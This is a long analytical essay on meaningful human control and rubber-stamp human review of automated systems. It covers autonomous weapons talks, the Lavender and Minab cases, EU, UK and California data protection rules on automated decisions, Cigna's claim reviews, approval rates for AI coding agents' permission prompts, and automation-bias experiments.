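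Patent law can't divide a claim in this way. Either the named people invented what the claim covers or they didn't, so a low threshold would give them the whole claim. The patent office gave Morgan, Ruth's colleague, no credit for making the transaxle's casing out of steel, though a similarly minor change to a picture might well have earned a narrow copyright. But patent law would become more lenient than copyright if courts decided that fully understanding a machine's design amounts to conceiving it, because an inventor wouldn't need to edit anything, while an author would still need to add something of her own.

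Copyright's test would also assess the wrong things in an invention. The square fittings that stopped the railing's cables from turning were valuable because of how they worked, and copyright does not protect how things work. It also does not require an author to understand what she has arranged. The footbridge engineer could arrange the agent's drawings in an original way, add her own captions, and own the copyright in the layout and captions without knowing why the deck is as thick as it is.

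## What does meaningful human control demand?

A commander who launches a weapon that finds its own targets has to answer for whatever it hits, so she needs to understand it in a way that a copyright owner seldom needs to understand her own drawings. "Meaningful human control" means the kind of control that would make it fair to hold the commander responsible. Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) states the principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

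Diplomats and scholars took up the phrase partly because the alternatives seemed weaker. A person can be "in the loop" without deciding anything, and "judgment" sounded more passive than "control". Researchers have since applied the idea outside warfare. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, list work on automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, extends it to scholarship, asking people who write ethics papers with AI to publish records of how they worked. Loi published such records for his own paper, though language models drafted them too, under his direction.

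### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. CCW GGE LAWS (2025), a draft from the treaty's group of government experts, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. Other governments replied that existing law places duties on states and people, not on machines, and may leave gaps in accountability.

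By August the draft was more detailed. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep a paragraph under which, for example, only humans could change a weapon's target parameters. The draft also required weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that the Red Cross considered this essential to meaningful human control because a commander can hardly control a weapon if she cannot anticipate what it will do.

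Some of this detail was cut on the last day of the September talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, says the two countries forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report still affirms human control and judgement but no longer requires predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These cuts removed several ways of checking whether humans are in control.

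Their report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this could cover a loose network of sensors and software whose parts change from one attack to the next. It may then be unclear what a person has to control.

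On 21 November 2026 the member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia held out until half past three on the last morning, when "elaborate" replaced "negotiate".

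Governments also disagree about what the remaining words require. A UN transcript records Turkey's understanding that references to control and judgement do not create a new legal standard or require constant, direct human control of a weapon.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has used a different phrase, requiring that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation.

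Suppose a ship's captain switches on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically. She exercises judgement in choosing when and where to switch it on, and that may be enough to meet the American requirement of "appropriate" human judgement. Someone who wants meaningful control would also ask whether the gun keeps doing what she intends while it runs. In practice the two requirements may differ less than this, since many supporters of meaningful control don't expect her to approve each shot either. But the word "appropriate" largely leaves the Pentagon to set its own standard.

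That standard may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026).

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a definition precise enough for engineers to use in design. They started from philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to run into the street and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person responds to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people behind it as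 a single such process, and they derive two necessary conditions for control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. If a commander would call off an attack because children were present, the system must correctly detect whether children are present and change its behaviour accordingly.

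A system can give the right answers and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was tracking the snow that appeared in most of the wolf pictures rather than the animals themselves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This understanding can come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink.

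On this account, a person can operate a weapon without having control of it. An operator who must press a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack, but has no information that could give her a reason not to press it. Another operator might have the information but still lack control because she misjudges what the machine can do or cannot react in time.

The switch is not necessary either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a commander can also exercise control earlier, by sending a weapon only where it will behave as she intends. They therefore disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who insist that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubt that current targeting procedures ensure this earlier control. Before launch, the commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law on that particular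 battlefield, the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off immediately. Official procedures can require these assessments without guaranteeing that she is able to make them.

A system can meet one condition without meeting the other. Suppose tests show that the captain's gun fires at missiles and holds fire for airliners, in all weathers and near any coast. It responds to the distinction that she and the navy care about, so it meets the tracking condition. But the engineers who understand the gun think its use is entirely the navy's responsibility. The captain accepts responsibility for it, but wrongly believes that it can also recognise small private planes. Nobody both understands the gun's limits and feels answerable for what it does, so it fails the tracing condition. It may work perfectly for years, but nobody is well placed to notice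 when it is about to go wrong.

A landmine can fail in the opposite way. An officer lays one to stop enemy soldiers. She knows exactly how it works and accepts that people will rightly blame her if it kills a child, so the mine meets the tracing condition. But it would explode under a child just as it would under a soldier. It fails the tracking condition because it can't respond to that difference, which matters to her.

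The mine would, oddly, pass both tests if the officer did not care who stepped on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept results of this kind. Meaningful human control is supposed to ensure that somebody is responsible, not that the person behaves well. In their view, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control, which is part of why she is guilty.

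### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who include van den Hoven, proposed four properties to make these conditions easier to apply. One of their examples is an employer whose AI system scores job applicants from recorded video interviews.

1. The system has an explicit moral domain, meaning a set of situations in which it may operate, and it stays inside them. Designers have to consider what the system should do as well as what it can do. The employer might conclude that nobody should score applicants' facial expressions at all.

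2. The people and the AI system have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If the employer thinks of teamwork as helping colleagues, and the system infers it from tone of voice, a high score may not mean what the employer takes it to mean.

3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should carry more responsibility than she has authority, or hold more authority than she has the ability to use. A manager who merely signs off on the system's recommendations has the authority to reject them, but without assessing the applicants herself she isn't able to use it properly.

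4. Explicit links connect what the system does with human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and an investigator should later be able to find the decisions that led to a given result.

The third property is the most useful for judging a signature, because it puts some of the blame on whoever arranged the work. An employer who gives a manager 500 recommendations to approve by lunchtime has made her responsible for something she can't do. The fourth is the easiest to check, at least for someone with access to the logs. But as in patent disputes, a log may not show what anyone understood.

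### Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal human control in war concerns Lavender, a system used by the Israeli army in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published *'Lavender'*, an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army knew that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One officer described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

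The army disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure therefore depends on the officers' accounts.

If the officers are right, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The check would have caught the system's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a policeman or a militant's cousin. The officer had the authority to stop a strike but lacked the time and information to know when to use it.

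The operation as a whole may still have been under human control. Commanders who knew the error rate and still allowed such brief checks would meet the tracing condition. If they were willing to accept the errors, the system may also have tracked their reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account would then place responsibility mainly on those commanders rather than on the officers approving names, which seems right.

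### The school in Minab

During the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. InternetUA, citing the Washington Post, reports that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day, but neither figure shows that software selected the school.

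The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Each suggested cause would be a different kind of failure. If the intelligence was outdated, even a careful officer with plenty of time might have approved the target, because her file would have described the building as it used to be. The tracking condition would have failed, since the people and databases together responded to an old fact about the building and not to the children inside it. It would make no difference whether a person or a program relied on the old record. If somebody ignored warnings, at least one person saw a reason to stop, but the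 operation did not respond to it. Over-reliance on AI would suggest that the people in charge did not understand its limits, which is a failure of tracing.

The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played in the strike. Having a human make the final decision doesn't establish meaningful control, since that person can be relying on a file that is years out of date. Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's role shows how far this case is from the fourth property, at least in public. The Pentagon may have records that link the strike to particular decisions, but the head of the company that built the model could not make that link.

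### Vagueness, reasons and speed

Critics argue that meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores the context in which people operate a system and gives designers little concrete guidance. The four properties partly respond to these criticisms. However, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the boundaries of the moral domain will remain blurred, and that checking whether a system stays within them requires deliberation rather than a yes-or-no test. In a briefing on the UN draft, Article 36 (2025) also accepted that the rules on control needed refining, but defended their basic structure.

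Law has always relied on vague words such as "reasonable", which courts define case by case. This is a fair defence of the phrase "meaningful human control" in hiring or road safety, where disputes regularly reach a judge. It is weaker for weapons, because few attacks ever come before a court and armies keep most of the evidence secret. Two informed people might well disagree about Lavender even with the full records, and at present they can't establish how long the checks took.

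Another objection is that the tracking condition requires human reasons but leaves open whose reasons count. Programmers, commanders and legislators may want different things, and a weapon can't always respond to all of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral and legal question, which a definition of control should not try to answer. For instance, a self-driving car should follow the traffic laws, not its owner's interpretation of them.

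The reply works best where a law already settles the matter. It works less well for the video interviews, where the employer wants to save time and the applicants want to present themselves in their own way. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Veluwenkamp, who also worked on the four properties, tries to remove an ambiguity in the account so that designers can apply it more easily. A clearer definition would still leave some disagreements about values. On the same evidence, Lavender could pass for someone who thinks it had to track its commanders' reasons and fail for someone who thinks it had to track the laws of war.

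The objection from speed is more practical. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though people may have spent longer on each target, because many can work at once and much of the preparation may happen earlier. But armies adopt these systems largely to act faster than their enemies, so a commander who insists on careful review gives up some of that advantage.

Defenders of the concept reply that people can exercise control in advance. Airline pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, and this is acceptable because engineers and inspectors have checked the system beforehand. Designers can also simplify the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes so they never meet a cyclist.

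This reply works well for the captain's gun on the open sea, where she can foresee nearly everything it might meet, but poorly for a list of thousands of people in a city. Nobody can know when the system is designed whether a particular man is a militant or who is in the house with him. Somebody has to look into each case, so an army that wants meaningful control over such a list must either employ many more people to check it or attack fewer targets.

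## When does the law treat human review as a rubber stamp?

An employer who asks a manager to approve 500 hiring recommendations by lunchtime may want her signature mainly for legal reasons. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing" when they have legal or similarly significant effects, as a job rejection usually does. Article 22 does not apply if the manager makes the decisions, but if the software makes them, the employer needs each applicant's explicit consent, a law that authorises the practice, or a contract that makes it necessary. An employer relying on consent or a contract must also let applicants reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

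*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing people's behaviour solely by automated processing. Because the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, a company can try to avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer.

### Authority, competence and all the data

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's output, with no real influence on the result, does not count as human involvement.

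The manager probably has the authority, and she may know a good deal about hiring. But if she reviews 500 recommendations in a four-hour morning, she has about 29 seconds for each. If each one is based on a 20-minute video interview, she can't have considered all the data.

People who contest a decision that software made alone also need a real reviewer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, quoted the European guidelines as requiring that this reviewer have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to a government notice, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

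### When the score is already the decision

Companies can also split the work, so that one firm calculates a score and an employee of another firm makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on this split in a case the EU's Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It told her the score and, in general terms, how scoring works, but kept the details secret and said its customers made the decisions.

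The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried that otherwise nobody could give the woman a proper explanation, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

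After this ruling, how much difference a person at the lender made matters, not just whether she worked there. That seems the right test, but the refusal rate isn't a full measure of it. A loan officer who reads every file may refuse nearly everyone with a poor score because they really are bad risks, and her refusal rate would then be the same as that of a colleague who reads only the score.

British guidance divides the steps differently. In an insurance example, the ICO treats the risk score as profiling and the premium based on it as the decision.

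### Uber's risk team

The clearest European ruling on nominal review came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to look at facts besides the software's findings.

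Although this procedure was decent on paper, the court found that Uber had closed three of the accounts by automated processing alone, because the company did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions. It saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków-based team had talked to a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, quotes the finding that the reviews, which a lower court had accepted, were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

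Uber lost because it could not show what the Kraków team had done, not because the court found that the team had done nothing. A company defending its human reviewers in Amsterdam therefore has a reason to keep good records. American patent law puts the burden of proof on the challenger instead, so a company with poor records of who conceived its invention may benefit from the gaps.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible. An interview is fairly weak proof that anybody weighed the answers, but it lets a driver supply facts that the software never had, such as a reason for an odd route. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for usually centring on the professional and neglecting the person whom the decision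 affects, whereas the Amsterdam judges paid attention to both.

A much larger case is less informative about rubber stamps. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and closed some permanently over ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so there was no reviewer's work to assess. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported in October that Uber had appealed.

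### The British standard

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, a British employer may let software reject applicants by itself if the employer tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The new rules give employers less reason to pretend that a human was meaningfully involved, though pretending would still let them avoid providing the safeguards.

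The Act does not define "meaningful". It tells decision-makers to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, and lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, is more specific. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
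- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks; and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

She should do this for every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The company should also record what she did.

The ICO does not count designing the system as involvement, because the designer can't alter a particular person's result. This is stricter than the theory of meaningful human control, under which a commander can exercise control in advance by choosing where a weapon may operate. It also differs from patent law, where people who build a model for a specific problem can be inventors of what it finds. The ICO's position makes sense for hiring, where each applicant may have circumstances that nobody foresaw.

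One of the ICO's examples sets a lower standard than its criteria. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement without specifying whether the manager asked about reasons for the lateness, such as a broken lift or a sick child, or has ever decided against a warning. The guidance was still unfinished in mid-November, when the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming.

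The same Act has a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who approves every output without reading it has had that opportunity, so the decisions would not count as entirely automated.

### California and the EU's AI Act

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Under the regulations, technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision.

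An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped this in 2025. As a result, the Californian rules would not cover the bank whose loan officer reads every file but nearly always follows the score. In Europe, the score itself might still count as a decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Adding a reviewer to a system that scores applicants does not remove this duty. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

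The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them but left the oversight requirement unchanged.

| | EU guidelines on Article 22 | UK draft guidance | California | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it before it takes effect | Authority to make or change it | Ability to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system |
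| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Can understand the system's capacities and limits |
| Information | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information | Enough about the system to interpret its output |
| Names automation bias | No | Not in its criteria | No | Yes |
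| Without adequate human involvement | Prohibited, with exceptions | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | Notice, access and opt-out duties, with exceptions | The system or its user breaks the Act |
| Legal duties apply from | 25 May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027; August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |

The first three standards require much the same of a reviewer. They differ more in what happens if she falls short, and only the British draft explicitly requires her to do all this every time. Only Article 14 addresses the risk that a competent, well-informed person with full authority may still defer to the machine. But being aware of this automation bias may not protect her from it, and the Act does not require anyone to show that she catches errors.

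It is hard to tell how many reviewers would pass. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. Many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, which the ICO takes to imply that people remain involved. That inference is weak because a company with a nominal reviewer would use the same label. In another survey, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, but that figure is self-reported.

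### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, thinks better definitions would not solve the problem. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require meaningful human input. Green argues that all of them depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people do badly.

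Second, he argues that the rules can make matters worse. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by saying that a human makes the final decision. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a secret commercial formula's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend. The court required written warnings about the formula's limits and said that the score could not determine the sentence. If judges can't correct for a bad score, these conditions made the formula more acceptable without making it safer.

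The present rules mostly assume that a qualified person with enough authority will oversee an algorithm effectively. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. He would not abolish human review, so his disagreement with its defenders is partly about who has to prove what.

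Human review has purposes besides catching the algorithm's errors. The Uber driver who got an interview could tell the interviewer things that were in no database, and a person who has lost her income may reasonably want somebody to answer her. These are good reasons to keep a human available, but they don't justify telling the public that the human makes the algorithm safe.

Britain's approach avoids part of Green's objection, because a company can admit that software made the decision. But the safeguards include human intervention, so the problem may return on appeal. An employee can rubber-stamp a decision on appeal as easily as she could have when it was first made.

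### The moral crumple zone

A nominal reviewer can also end up taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human absorbs the moral and legal damage, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include accidents for which the public blamed pilots or plant operators who had only limited control over complex automated systems.

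A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 both supports the idea and shows its limits. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that is likely when someone's job is to watch a machine that nearly always works.

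Elish's argument holds even when operators are partly at fault, as long as they carry more of the blame than their control over the system justifies. Data protection law largely avoids this problem because its duties fall on the company, so the Dutch authority fined Uber and not the employees in Kraków. The risk is greater in professions where one person signs the work. The North Carolina guidelines make an engineer completely responsible for AI-assisted work, which is fair only if she had the time and access needed to control it.

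### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet. Like the theory of meaningful human control, it draws on philosophical accounts of moral responsibility.

A human reviewer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. She needs access to the relevant knowledge about both the system and the case. She needs the self-control to act on her own decisions, which may be difficult if she is exhausted or panicking. Her intentions must also fit the role, so a reviewer who only wants to empty her queue fails this condition even if she could spot every mistake.

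The legal standards cover the first two conditions fairly well, under names such as authority and competence, but cover the other two much less. Article 14's mention of automation bias bears on self-control, and the AI system's designers can help by building a clear display or a stop button. No text in the table addresses what the employer rewards. If the hiring manager's bonus depends on speed, she has an incentive to approve whatever arrives, and training her in the system's logic won't change that. Sterz and colleagues do discuss how the working environment can help or hinder an overseer, so their conditions are more useful than a list of the reviewer's qualifications.

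Workload affects several of the conditions at once. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that review can be substantive only if reviewers have the time each item needs. Watching 500 interviews of 20 minutes takes about 167 hours, so the employer would need 42 managers to finish in a four-hour morning. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners who get less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less often valid.

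Hiring more reviewers may not help for long. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years in Naito's model. The model assumes growth continues and nothing else adds capacity, so it is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. It is most relevant where anyone can submit material, as in patent examination or peer review. A hospital with a fixed number of patients has more control over its workload.

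### 1.2 seconds per claim

One of the best-documented allegations of rubber-stamping outside war comes from American health insurance. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes PXDX, a system that checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for a given test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to reject 50.

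According to company records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna also expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so a right to contest the decision would have corrected few mistakes.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX existed to speed up payment for routine, fairly cheap procedures, and that it used simple code-matching, not AI. It also said that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. But a patient could still receive a bill for a test that her doctor had good reason to order. Cigna's points are relevant to how much harm the system did, but they don't explain what a doctor could have assessed in 1.2 seconds.

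GDPR's test is easy to apply here, although GDPR does not govern an American insurer's handling of American claims. The doctors had the authority to approve claims and the medical competence to judge them. If ProPublica's account is right, they did not consider the relevant data, because they did not open the files. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, they had causal power but no access to knowledge about the case.

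A defender of Cigna could say that someone at the company chose the list of diagnoses carefully, and that reading each file would have added little. If so, the human contribution was in choosing the list. Individual doctors' signatures misled patients about where the decision was made.

### Approving an agent's requests

A similar pattern occurs on a smaller scale with AI coding agents, which often ask the user for permission before editing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. The company worried that people who see so many prompts stop paying close attention, and it built an automatic check to handle some of the decisions.

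The figure does not prove that users are careless. Most requests may be harmless, such as a command to list the files in a folder, and a careful user would allow nearly all of those. She may also approve an edit quickly because she can undo it and plans to read all the changes at the end. A low approval rate would not prove that she was careful either, since she might be refusing good requests that she didn't understand. The rate depends on both how often the agent is right and how well the person checks, so it cannot measure the checking alone.

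Another of the company's studies, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), shows that approval rates can be misleading. New users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Their approval rate would be close to 100%, although they may direct the agent more than a beginner who clicks through every prompt.

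Regulators are therefore right to treat constant agreement as a reason to investigate, not as proof of rubber-stamping. Data Protection Report (2019), a law firm's blog, describes ICO advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, and that agreement without a demonstrable assessment may make a decision solely automated. Very short review times can be stronger evidence than a high approval rate, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, whether or not the software was right. Longer times are less conclusive, since a reviewer who keeps each file open for ten minutes may have read it carefully or may have been doing something else.

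## How often do people accept wrong answers from a machine?

Researchers can test how carefully reviewers check by planting wrong answers and counting how many people accept them, which an approval rate alone cannot show. In recent experiments, people made errors after wrong advice between 8% and 80% of the time. The participants included army cadets, radiologists and online workers, and the researchers did not all measure the same thing, so an average would mean very little.

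### Commission, omission and their causes

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. Suppose the footbridge engineer runs her drawings through a program that looks for faults. If she thickens a beam that was already thick enough because the program recommended it, she makes a commission error. If she misses a railing that is too low because she was waiting for a warning and the program gave none, she makes an omission error.

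Researchers have proposed several reasons why people accept wrong answers from a machine. Attention is limited, so people with other work to do give less of it to what the machine is already monitoring. Checking an answer also takes more effort than accepting it, which often takes one click. And people learn to trust a system that has been reliable. An engineer who has looked into 200 warnings and found all of them correct has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Her trust is a bias only if it exceeds what the program's record and the stakes justify, which an outsider may find hard to judge.

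Much of the early research was about aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its instructions even when the other instruments correctly showed something else. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners made such errors, and that training and instructions did not prevent them.

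### Accepting an error and being misled by it

The rate at which people accept a machine's wrong answers can overstate how often the machine misleads them. Suppose a radiologist sees a wrong suggestion on each of 100 scans and misreads 60 of them. If she would have misread 35 without the suggestions, they added about 25 errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast scans, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. On its own, that rule would also count mistakes the trainee would have made anyway.

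The 60 errors show how poorly the radiologist catches the machine's mistakes, which matters to a regulator who relies on her to do so. The 25 lost readings show how much the machine worsened her judgement. Researchers can calculate that loss only if they know how well she reads without the machine, and many experiments don't measure this.

### Online workers and cadets

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the causes of automation bias with a large experiment from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. The results cover the last seven tables, in which four of the figures were wrong.

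Workers accepted more wrong figures when the errors were harder to see. They accepted 18% of the figures that contained a wrong digit, about 23% of those that came from the wrong year or category of emissions, and 69% of those where catching the error required understanding the rules about which emissions count. Overall, they judged about two thirds of the figures correctly, only modestly better than the 57% (four out of seven) they would have got right by rejecting every figure unread.

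Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes the supposed AI caused. A worker who misunderstood the rules would probably have picked a wrong figure without a suggestion too.

Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other workers did, as one would expect if people avoid effort. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no worse. Bengio and colleagues mention only the first effect.

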